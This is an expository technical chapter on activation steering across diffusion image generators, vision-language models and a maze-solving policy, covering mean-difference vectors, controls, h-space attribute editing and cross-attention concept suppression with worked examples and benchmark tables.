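# Steering image generators, vision-language models and reinforcement-learning policies

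## What activation steering is and what it acts on in each kind of model

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing its internal numbers while it runs. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to weights set in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while steering keeps them fixed and changes the activation at one or more layers. The later layers then compute from the altered numbers. Steering adds little computation. In image generators, it takes one vector addition for each block of layers, according to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026).

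The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a taxi, whose activation would be roughly the sum of directions for "taxi", "yellow" and "metallic". If the hypothesis is right, an edit along the "yellow" direction should change how the network treats the colour and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from language models, so other kinds of network need their own tests.

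Steering vectors, the directions that an operator adds or removes, were first used in language models too. Subramani, Suresh and Peters extracted them from pretrained models in 2022 to control what the models wrote, according to *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026). The following year, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a maze-solving agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a "cheese vector" to weaken the agent's pursuit of its goal. Also in 2023, Turner and colleagues described activation addition for language models; Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid worked on both projects. Research on image generators developed over the same period, largely independently. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) note that the method that became standard for language models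 is less common in vision, partly because suitable pairs of images are much harder to make than pairs of sentences.

### Building a steering vector from contrast pairs

That recipe starts from contrast pairs, two inputs that differ only in the concept of interest. Zeng and colleagues use sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The experimenter runs both through the network, records the activation of each at a chosen layer, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over all N pairs:

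v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the member of pair i that has the concept, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the member that lacks it. The result is the mean-difference vector. For example, if activations had only two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average would be (2, 0), which keeps what the pairs share and cancels what is specific to each. The inputs do not have to be paired. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines the vector as the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate vector, and the experimenter picks one.

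An input usually produces many activations at a layer, one for each token (a word piece, or a vector that stands for part of an image), but the recipe uses only one per input. For text, Zeng and colleagues put the contrasting word last and use the last token's activation. For images, they average over all the image tokens. To make each image pair, they generated a baseline picture and had an editing model make the person happier in one copy and sadder in the other, keeping the pose, framing and background the same. They inspected every pair by hand, and fewer than 5% of the edits failed and needed another attempt. They used 100 pairs for each concept.

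The examples used to build a steering vector should differ only in the concept, and this is easy to get wrong. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors for four language models from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". A vector that represented the meaning should have pushed toward that meaning's new letter. The vectors kept pushing toward the original letters, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the push toward the intended meaning was −0.33. Under the original lettering the two measures are the same, at 4.63, so an ordinary evaluation could not have distinguished them. On a second dataset, of everyday moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning.

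Inspecting a steering vector also doesn't show whether it will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the mean difference with the quality of steering across 50 behaviours of language models and found no meaningful relation. Other ways to obtain a direction include training a classifier and using its weights or, as Meral and colleagues do, adjusting the vector until the steered model's output matches that of a target model. Vectors obtained in these ways also have to be applied to find out whether they work.

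### Adding a direction and removing one

Two operations cover most of the practice. Addition moves the activation h along the steering vector by an amount that the steering strength α sets:

h' = h + αv

Projection removal takes out whatever component the activation already has along a direction u of length 1:

h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. Take h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), which is the vector (2, 0) from above scaled to length 1. Adding u with α = 2 gives (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). For removal, h·u = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the operation subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Both edits leave the second number unchanged, which here represents everything else the network has computed.

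Addition and removal give different results on other inputs. Removal leaves the activation (0, 4), from an input without the concept, unchanged, while addition shifts it by the same amount as any other activation. Plain subtraction is therefore imprecise for suppression, since α = −3 exactly cancels the concept in (3, 4) but pushes (0, 4) past absence to (−3, 4). Removal measures how much of the concept each activation contains and subtracts that amount. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) writes removal as (I − βuuᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix and β sets how much of the component to take out. With β = 1, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) again, and with β = 2 it becomes (−3, 4), a reflection to the other side. The formula needs u to have length 1. With the unscaled (2, 0) and β = 1, it would subtract (12, 0) from (3, 4) and return (−9, 4).

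Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale their vectors differently. Zeng and colleagues normalise every vector to length 1. Gao and colleagues add the raw mean difference, multiplied by 0.8 in their main experiments. De Senneville and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the activation's length, so α = 1 means an edit as long as the activation. Under every convention, too much strength ruins the output. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, text showed the concept most clearly at 0.4 of the strength range they tried. Its fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of normal at that point, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Images degraded more slowly and kept about 90% of their coherence at 0.6 of the range.

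### What there is to steer in each kind of model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many denoising steps. Meral and colleagues run Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 40 steps. The whole network runs at every step, so one image produces 40 activations at each layer, and the experimenter must decide whether to use one vector for all of them. Gaintseva and colleagues compute a separate vector for every step. *SHIFT* (2026), by Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, computes one vector at the first step from pairs like "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style" and reuses it throughout. Meral and colleagues use one vector for the early half of the steps and another for the late half, reasoning that early steps settle an image's layout and late steps its detail.

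The text prompt reaches the image by one of two routes. Many generators have cross-attention layers, which compute a vector for each image patch from the words of the prompt and add it to that patch's activation. Gaintseva and colleagues steer the output of these layers because the prompt enters nowhere else in the models they treat. Many of these models are U-Nets, which compress the image representation into a narrow middle layer and then expand it again. The activations at the narrowest point are called the h-space, and researchers commonly steer there too. Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, instead keeps the prompt's tokens and the image's tokens in two parallel streams, with joint attention layers in which every token draws on both. An experimenter can therefore steer the text stream, the image stream, or both.

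Guidance, a standard method for making images follow the prompt more closely, further complicates steering. At each step the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler combines the two predictions, v_prompt and v_empty, as v_empty + w(v_prompt − v_empty), with w above 1. With w = 4, a change to the prompted prediction is multiplied by 4, and the same change to the empty-prompt prediction by −3. The effects of adding the same steering vector in both passes therefore mostly cancel, so Meral and colleagues use separate vectors for each pass. One of their sets for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contains 188 vectors, whereas a language-model experiment might use one.

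A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. De Senneville and colleagues divide it into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of image tokens. A language model processes these together with the question's tokens. A final matrix turns the language model's last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token of its answer. In Qwen3-VL-4B, their main test model, the language model works with vectors of 2,560 numbers and scores 151,936 possible tokens. The experimenter can steer inside the language model, where the method used for text models applies with little change, or edit the image tokens before the language model receives them. When the image tokens are edited, the concept is spread over several of them, and de Senneville and colleagues change only those that cover the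 relevant object, such as a yellow taxi that they steer toward "pink". Unified multimodal models, which Zeng and colleagues study, also generate images with the same weights that generate their text.

A policy is the network inside an agent that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. The maze policy of Mini and colleagues takes a 64 × 64 pixel image and returns probabilities for five actions (four directions of movement and doing nothing). It has 15 convolutional layers, which process the image as a set of grids. About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers (32,768 in total). The policy has no prompt to vary, so the contrast pair has to come from the environment. Mini and colleagues used the same maze with and without the cheese, and a single pair was enough to build a vector. The policy runs again at every move,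 and each move changes what the agent observes next, so a small shift in the probabilities at one junction can send it down a different route.

### Three controls

A change in output after steering does not by itself show that the vector carried the concept, because almost any push on an activation may disturb a network, and some disturbances look like the desired effect. The usual control repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length. However, networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others, so vectors of equal length can disturb them by different amounts. Luo and colleagues corrected for this when testing a vector meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B favour the truth over agreement with the user. They tuned the strength of each vector, real or random, until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real vector raised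 the behaviour score by 4.23. The 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, and none raised it as much as the real vector.

Outperforming random vectors shows that a steering vector's direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) typically differs from zero by only about 1/√d. Luo and colleagues measured a spread of 0.014, so their random directions were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.30 to the steering vector produced 73% of the full effect. These measurements cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

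A stricter comparison randomly chooses which member of each contrast pair counts as having the concept, then computes the vector as before. A vector made with these shuffled labels uses the same inputs, layer and arithmetic as the real one, but lacks its consistent link to the concept. In the same audit, 4 of 320 shuffled vectors outperformed the real one, so the result missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four pointed in a similar direction to the real vector, with cosine similarities above 0.80.

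An extreme case shows why. If every pair gave the difference (1, 0), then any shuffled average would be some multiple of (1, 0), and after scaling to unit length it would be either the original vector or its exact opposite. More generally, with u as the direction of the real mean difference and dᵢ as the difference for pair i, the typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

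where rms is the root mean square over the pairs and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not help. For the audited vector A was 0.61, and the measured spread of cosines was 0.58. Failure against shuffled labels is thus weak evidence against a vector whose pairs agree strongly with one another, while success is strong evidence for it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines next to the test result.

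Inputs unrelated to the concept are used to check for side effects, since a vector can produce the intended effect and damage much else. De Senneville and colleagues steered an attribute of an object in an image and then asked the model about the object's other attributes and its name. They set every method to the strength at which it succeeded 40% of the time, because otherwise a weaker method would seem to have fewer side effects only because it changed less. Directions from class averages, which are closely related to the mean-difference vector, flipped 6.3% of the unrelated yes-or-no answers and changed the object's name in 19.7% of cases. Directions they derived from the model's own computation of the answer flipped 2.6% of the unrelated answers and changed the name in 4.7% of cases.

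Luo and colleagues found a subtler failure when they tested their truth-over-agreement vectors on 64 facts, each stated once wrongly and once correctly by the user. They used two language models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vectors raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, they also lowered it when the user was correct, which fits a general tendency to contradict people.

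## Editing an attribute through the bottleneck of a diffusion model

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, wanted to use diffusion models to change one attribute of an existing picture, for example to make the person in a photograph smile. Each of their models generated one kind of picture (faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or painted portraits) and took no text prompt, so a user could not ask for a smile. Kwon and colleagues instead added a shift, Δh, to the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, which they named the h-space. Δh is a steering vector with a separate value for each denoising step.

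### From a photograph to noise and back

The experimenter first needs the noise from which the model would have produced the photograph. A deterministic sampler called DDIM makes it possible to find it. At step t the network receives the noisy picture xₜ and predicts the noise ε in it. The sampler then computes the slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁ as a sum of two terms:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ

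Dₜ = √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε

The step number t counts down to 0, and aₜ is a preset number that rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. Pₜ is the model's current estimate of the clean picture. Dₜ, the direction term, adds back the amount of noise needed for the next step.

DDIM draws no random numbers, so the experimenter can run it backwards from the photograph to its noise. The reversal is only approximate, and its errors carry over into the edit. An exact backward step would need the network's prediction for the noisier picture, which isn't available yet, so the method uses the prediction for the cleaner one. Kwon and colleagues call the reconstruction nearly perfect, but Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, describe the reversal as unstable on real images because the errors of this approximation propagate from step to step.

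Kwon and colleagues denoise from the recovered noise in three phases. In the early steps, they add Δhₜ to the h-space activation hₜ. In the middle steps, they run DDIM unchanged. In the last steps, they mix in fresh random noise, which improves image quality. They attribute most of the lost quality to DDIM itself and little to the edit.

The edit should be made in the early steps because those determine the high-level content. To decide where to stop, Kwon and colleagues use LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, computed from the features of an image-recognition network. Editing ends at the step where the estimate Pₜ comes within 0.33 of the original picture, and the fresh noise starts where the distance between the noisy picture xₜ and the original has fallen to 1.2. They found both values by trial. A longer editing phase changes the picture more, and some attributes need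 more change than others. Turning a face into a Pixar character, for example, takes more than adding a smile. For targets that need more change, they lower the 0.33 threshold by an amount that grows with the distance between the text descriptions of the source and the target. The experimenter therefore has to choose the right range of steps for each attribute, as well as the right steering strength.

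### Why the shift enters only one term

Adding Δh makes the network predict a different noise, ε + Δε. If the sampler uses the new prediction in both terms, xₜ₋₁ changes by

(√(1 − aₜ₋₁) − √(aₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ)/aₜ)) · Δε

The left square root comes from Dₜ and the right one from Pₜ. They have opposite signs because Pₜ subtracts the predicted noise and Dₜ adds it back. In a sampler with many small steps, aₜ and aₜ₋₁ are nearly equal, so the two roots are nearly equal too. With aₜ = 0.5000 and aₜ₋₁ = 0.5005, the bracket is 0.7068 − 0.7075 = −0.0007, so about 99.9% of the shift cancels.

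Kwon and colleagues therefore put the shift into Pₜ alone. Their asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, is

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε(xₜ | Δhₜ)) + Dₜ(ε(xₜ))

where ε(xₜ | Δhₜ) is the prediction with Δhₜ added at the bottleneck and ε(xₜ) the prediction without it. In the example the factor on Δε becomes −0.7075, a thousand times larger. The price is a second run of the network at every editing step.

The cancellation is less of an obstacle than this suggests. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) put the shift into both terms and still obtained edits in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. They found that Asyrp mainly amplifies edits, and that increasing the steering strength without it gave very similar pictures with half the computation.

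The formula suggests that this is because the small factor that multiplies the shift also multiplies the model's own noise prediction at every step, and over hundreds of steps those predictions still turn noise into a face. A shift that points the same way at each step can also build up. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated the cancellation with random noise, which would mostly average out. The cancellation is also weaker in samplers that take fewer, larger steps. With aₜ = 0.50 and aₜ₋₁ = 0.55, about a tenth of the shift remains.

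### Learning the shift from a pair of phrases

Kwon and colleagues train a small network of two convolutional layers to output Δhₜ from the activation hₜ and the step number. The training loss uses CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions to vectors in a shared space, with matching ones close together. Let ΔT be the CLIP vector of "smiling face" minus that of "face", and let ΔI be the CLIP vector of the edited estimate of the clean picture minus that of the original estimate. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between ΔI and ΔT, plus a penalty on how far the edited estimate departs from the original. Each attribute needs its own network, which trains on 1,000 pictures in about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

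The learned shifts behaved much as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. A shift optimised for one face produced the same change in others. The average of the shifts for 20 faces worked almost as well as the individual ones, as did a single vector used for all the editing steps. Scaling the shift scaled the smile, and a negative scale changed faces in the opposite direction, although the training had never covered negative scales. Adding several shifts changed several attributes at once. As a control, Kwon and colleagues tried a random direction with the magnitude of the smile shift, which changed the face only slightly. At three times that magnitude, it produced varied changes in pictures that still looked real. The evidence for these properties is example pictures, with no measured success rates.

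Eighty people chose between the h-space edits and those of DiffusionCLIP, the only competing method tested, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits overall in 94.9% of choices for ordinary face attributes, 76.8% for churches, and 63.1% for changes that took faces outside the training data, such as a Neanderthal or a painter's style.

### Directions without a trained network

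Haas and colleagues computed useful directions directly from the activations. Their supervised method uses the mean-difference vector, which is the average activation for one group of pictures minus the average for another. They generated faces, scored each one with a classifier for 40 facial attributes, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures as the two groups. A few labelled pictures were enough to find a smile direction in h-space, whereas the same method needed more than 200 when applied to the starting noise. The method also works on photographs. They ran the sampler backwards on pictures of 100 people with neutral and strong expressions and recorded the activations along the way.

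Two of their other methods need no labels. One applies principal component analysis to the h-space activations of many generated faces to find the directions along which the activations vary most. Several leading components corresponded to pose, gender, age and smile. A person has to identify these attributes by looking at the edited pictures. Random directions of the same length did little at small strengths and degraded the picture at large ones.

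The principal components mostly changed the whole face, so for local edits Haas and colleagues looked for directions using a single picture. They used the derivatives of the network's output with respect to hₜ to find the directions in h-space that change the output for that picture the most. These directions closed the eyes, opened the mouth or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. With a mask over one region, the method finds directions that act mainly there. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) also works from single pictures, but it changes the noisy picture xₜ itself and uses the U-Net's activations to choose the directions in which to change it.

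*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns a fixed number K of directions through training. Each training step picks one of the K directions and a strength at random, then generates two pictures from the same noise, one with the shift and one without. A second network, the reconstructor, predicts the direction and strength from the two pictures. Training the shifts and the reconstructor together favours directions with clearly different effects. On its own, this training turned every picture into the same meaningless pattern, which is easy to identify. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell shifted pictures from unshifted ones, and trained the shifts to fool it. Because the attributes are unknown in advance, they could not tune the range of diffusion steps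 to each one, so they ended the shift at step 400 or 500 of 1,000 for a whole dataset.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, anime faces, celebrity photographs and dogs. Picture quality changed little. On the celebrity faces, the FID (a distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better) was 16.70 with shifts and 15.79 without. Sixteen assessors then judged which directions produced a smooth, consistent and easily understood change, and marked 52% for digits, 36% for anime faces, 31% for dogs and 28% for celebrity faces. The reconstructor's accuracy ran in the opposite order, from 77% on digits to 93% on celebrity faces, so people often can't name a direction that a network can identify. Part of the gap comes from K, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately set higher than the number of separate attributes they expected (32 for digits, 256 for celebrity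 faces and dogs).

All these label-free methods work best on data with a regular layout. When Haas and colleagues applied theirs to models of churches and bedrooms, the directions changed the pictures but were harder to interpret than those for faces.

### Attributes that change together

If people with glasses in the training data tend to be older, steering along a glasses direction will also make a face look somewhat older. Haas and colleagues measured this effect for five directions by editing generated faces and using CLIP to score how much each attribute changed. They then tried to remove the unwanted attributes from each direction by projection removal, applied to the steering vector instead of the activation. For example, subtracting the glasses vector's component along the age vector makes it perpendicular to the age vector. When there were several unwanted attributes, they removed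 all of their directions together.

| Direction | Change in its own attribute, before → after | Largest change in another attribute, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.31 (gender) → 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 (age) → 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 (gender) → 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.58 (age) → 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.66 (gender) → 0.13 (smile) |

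Before the projection, the smile, glasses and hat directions each changed some other attribute more than their own. Afterwards, every direction changed its own attribute most, though only narrowly for glasses. The glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, and the gender direction lost about two fifths of its intended effect. Perpendicular directions in h-space evidently do not guarantee separate changes in the image, because the layers after the bottleneck are nonlinear. The method also needs a list of attributes to protect, and it does not remove correlations with attributes missing from that list.

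### Keeping the activation's length

Adding Δh also changes the activation's length. For example, adding the perpendicular shift (−4, 3) to h = (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (−1, 7), which has length 7.07. A U-Net also has skip connections, which copy activations from its compressing half to its expanding half and bypass the bottleneck. The lengths of the bottleneck and skip activations normally vary together, and breaking that relation causes visible artefacts. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024), which uses h-space to place the content of one image in another, addresses this problem by interpolating between activations while matching their lengths.

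*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rotates the bottleneck activation by a chosen angle, which keeps its length constant. It takes its directions from StyleGAN, an older type of image generator with internal channels that control fairly separate features. For each training photograph, it uses StyleGAN to produce a plain reconstruction and a version with one channel altered, then adds the same noise to both. The angle and direction between their bottleneck activations define the edit, which the method applies to the activation of the real photograph. One network learns to predict this rotation for every attribute, whereas Asyrp needs a separate network for each.

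Sun and colleagues run an unedited copy of the picture alongside the edited one and always compute the rotation from the copy. Otherwise, errors in early steps distort the input for later ones, and the person's identity drifts.

GeoNaviDiff reached an FID of 26.8 on faces, against 53.9 for Asyrp, and 18.9 on cars, against 28.5. A measure of change outside the intended region fell from 0.18 to 0.08 on faces. GeoNaviDiff differs from Asyrp in its directions, its geometry and its use of the unedited copy, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of keeping the length fixed. It also needs a StyleGAN for the kind of picture being edited.

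### From attributes to styles

The skip connections also limit what a bottleneck edit can change. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two generated faces, the images exchanged features such as gender but kept their backgrounds. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that their edits changed the main object but seldom the overall style or the object's surroundings.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, nevertheless used h-space for style. They took Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model that still has a U-Net, and added a small network that outputs Δh, trained on 500 to 1,800 paintings by one artist. Every painting had the same caption, "A painting", so the model got no information about the artist from the caption. Training used the ordinary diffusion objective, predicting the noise in a noised painting, and changed only the small network.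 Kwon and colleagues edit only in the early steps, whereas Lee and colleagues apply the shift at every step, along with a separate correction that preserves the content of the photograph.

They compared the result with methods that retrain part of the model or, like Textual Inversion, learn a new word for the style. For Van Gogh, Chagall and Renoir, the h-space method gave the most varied pictures and the fewest that closely resembled existing paintings. Textual Inversion had a better FID for all three artists (7.67 against 9.46 for Van Gogh) and preserved the content of the photograph better. A learned shift in h-space can thus reproduce an artist's style, but with some loss of fidelity.

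Kwon and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all state-of-the-art diffusion models used a U-Net. Newer diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no narrow middle layer, so experimenters have to steer them somewhere else.

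## Suppressing a concept through cross-attention

The h-space edits change a picture that someone has chosen to edit, but a company that offers an image generator to the public often needs a model that never depicts certain content, such as nudity, a copyrighted character or a living painter's style. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, call this concept suppression or concept erasure, and distinguish it from machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, typically by retraining. Their survey covers methods that act on the text encoder, on cross-attention or elsewhere in the U-Net, and many of these methods train something new for each concept. CASteer (cross-attention steering), by Gaintseva and colleagues, needs no training and applies mean-difference vectors to the outputs of the cross-attention layers.

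### Building the vectors

A cross-attention layer computes a query vector q from each image patch, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each token j of the prompt. The patch then receives a weighted sum of the values:

c = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = softmax(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key list, and the softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. A patch whose query matches the key of "dog" receives mostly the value vector of "dog". CASteer edits the sum c.

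Gaintseva and colleagues use a short proof to argue for editing the cross-attention outputs directly rather than editing the prompt's embeddings, which might seem simpler because every layer reads them. A small change δ to the embeddings shifts the outputs by Gδ, where G is a matrix of derivatives. These shifts usually cover only part of the output space, while a direct edit can move the outputs anywhere, so the best direct edit of a given size is at least as good as the best edit through the embeddings. The proof holds only for small changes and compares the best possible edits, so it doesn't show that a mean-difference vector is close to the best.

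To build the vectors, the experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ only by the concept. For Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues used category names from the ImageNet dataset, in pairs such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco". The model generates an image from each prompt, starting from the same noise, and the experimenter saves the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. Each output contains one vector per image patch. For each layer and step, the experimenter averages these vectors over the patches and then over the prompts, keeping prompts with and without the concept separate. Subtracting the "without" average from the "with" average and scaling the difference to length 1 gives the steering vector s for that layer and step.

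Gaintseva and colleagues write the last step as division by the vector's squared length, but their argument holds only for a unit vector. If the mean difference is (2, 0), dividing by its length gives (1, 0), while dividing by its squared length gives (0.5, 0). With (0.5, 0), the update below would remove only a quarter of the concept from a patch.

To see what the steering vectors contained, Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the model's cross-attention outputs with them, so that no other information from the prompt reached the image. The vectors for "hat" produced only female figures wearing hats. The prompt pairs had the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the subtraction should have cancelled the girl, but evidently did so only in part.

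### Removal, reflection and clipping

During generation, CASteer changes the output c at every patch, layer and step:

c' = c − β(s·c)s

Because s has length 1, the dot product s·c measures how much of the concept the patch contains. Gaintseva and colleagues mapped these values for Snoopy in SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. The values were high at the patches that became Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog. So the edit acts mainly where the concept appears, even though the averaging discards the concept's location.

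In the earlier example with s = (1, 0), β = 1 removes the concept from (3, 4) and leaves (0, 4), while β = 2 reflects (3, 4) to (−3, 4). Removal shortens the activation from 5 to 4, but reflection keeps its length at 5, which is why Gaintseva and colleagues chose β = 2.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that removal (β = 1) is the smallest edit that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the concept, and that reflection (β = 2) is the smallest edit that reverses the correlation. Both proofs assume that the activations have mean zero, equal spread in every direction and no correlation between directions. Suppose that patches with the concept average 3 on the first number. If there are equally many patches without it, they must average −3 for the overall mean to be zero. Removal sets the first number to 0, halfway between the two averages, while reflection moves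 3 to −3. Real activations need not satisfy the assumptions, but this may be why β = 2 suppresses more. In SDXL, a detector found 282 exposed body parts without steering, 86 with β = 1 and 27 with β = 2.

The reflection causes trouble for a patch that is already on the negative side. For c = (−3, 4), the dot product is −3, and β = 2 gives (−3, 4) − 2 × (−3) × (1, 0) = (3, 4). The edit has inserted the concept into a patch that lacked it. Clipping prevents this by treating every negative dot product as 0:

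c' = c − β · max(s·c, 0) · s

With clipping, (−3, 4) stays as it is, and (3, 4) still becomes (−3, 4). Without clipping, the first number of (−3, 4) becomes 3 at β = 2 and 9 at β = 4, so the problem grows with β. Experiments on SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, fit this account. Without clipping, detections of exposed body parts fell from 91 to 9 at β = 2, then rose to 21 at β = 4. With clipping, they stayed at 2 from β = 2 to β = 4. Clipping does not protect a different concept that has a positive dot product with s.

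### Reducing the cost

Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 prompt pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy. For nudity, they combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 additions such as "on the street" or "playing guitar" to make 210 pairs. They repeated the Snoopy test with different prompts and random seeds, and found that using more than 50 pairs changed the results little.

Some generators have a distilled version trained to produce an image in one to four steps. For SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues computed the vectors from a single step of the distilled version, SDXL-Turbo, and reused them at all 30 steps of the full model. Computing the vectors on one V100 graphics card took about 7 minutes for 50 pairs and 28 minutes for 210. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no distilled version, so the main experiments on it used a separate vector for each step. Using only the vectors from the first step worked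 almost as well, with 10 nudity detections remaining compared with 7 for the full set.

To suppress two unrelated concepts, the method makes their steering vectors perpendicular and applies both edits. Suppressing Snoopy and nudity together left 15 nudity detections. To suppress harmful content in general, the method uses the average of the vectors for several kinds of harm.

It is also possible to build the edit into the weights. In SDXL and SANA, each cross-attention layer ends by multiplying its input h by a matrix W, so that c = Wh. The update without clipping is a matrix multiplication too, and the two combine into one:

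c' = (I − βssᵀ)Wh = W'h

Storing W' in place of W keeps the model at its original speed. The original formula uses β = 1, but *MidSteer* notes that the reflection can go into the weights as well. The weights are the same at every denoising step, so this works only with one vector for all steps. Storing the change in the weights also rules out clipping, because taking a maximum is not a matrix multiplication. Without clipping, detections rise only from 26 to 27 on SDXL, but from 2 to 9 on SANA.

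### CLIP score and FID

Evaluations of suppression usually report the CLIP score and the FID. The CLIP score is the cosine between the CLIP vectors of a picture and a text, usually multiplied by 100. When the text is the caption, the score measures how well the picture matches the prompt. When the text is the name of the suppressed concept, a lower score means the picture contains less of that concept. The original definition multiplies the cosine by a further 2.5, which many later papers omit. Gaintseva and colleagues seem to include this factor in their Snoopy tests, where scores reach 78.5, but omit it for ordinary captions, where scores are near 31.

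The FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the evaluator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 9 + 1 = 10. Identical sets score 0. When the reference set consists of real photographs, a low FID indicates realistic and varied pictures. When it consists of the unedited model's own pictures, a low FID means that the edit changed little, which is good for concepts the edit should preserve but bad for the one it should remove.

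### Nudity and other unsafe content

The usual test set for unsafe content is I2P, 4,703 prompts that mostly lead to inappropriate pictures, often without explicitly asking for them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) used it with NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts. Gaintseva and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured general quality on 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. They compared against AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, and SAeUron, which suppresses features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary).

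| Method | Chest, genitals, buttocks | Feet, belly, armpits | All detections | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 304 | 342 | 646 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 21 | 23 | 28.14 | 17.18 |
| SAeUron | 8 | 10 | 18 | 30.89 | 14.37 |
| CASteer without clipping | 9 | 3 | 12 | 30.69 | 13.28 |
| CASteer with clipping | 7 | 0 | 7 | 31.09 | 13.02 |

With clipping, detections fell from 646 to 7, and quality on the COCO captions hardly changed. The totals overstate the difference between this method and the others, because more than half of the original detections were of feet, bellies and armpits. On the remaining body parts, CASteer and SAeUron are practically equal, and AdvUnlearn does better than both, though its images match their captions less well.

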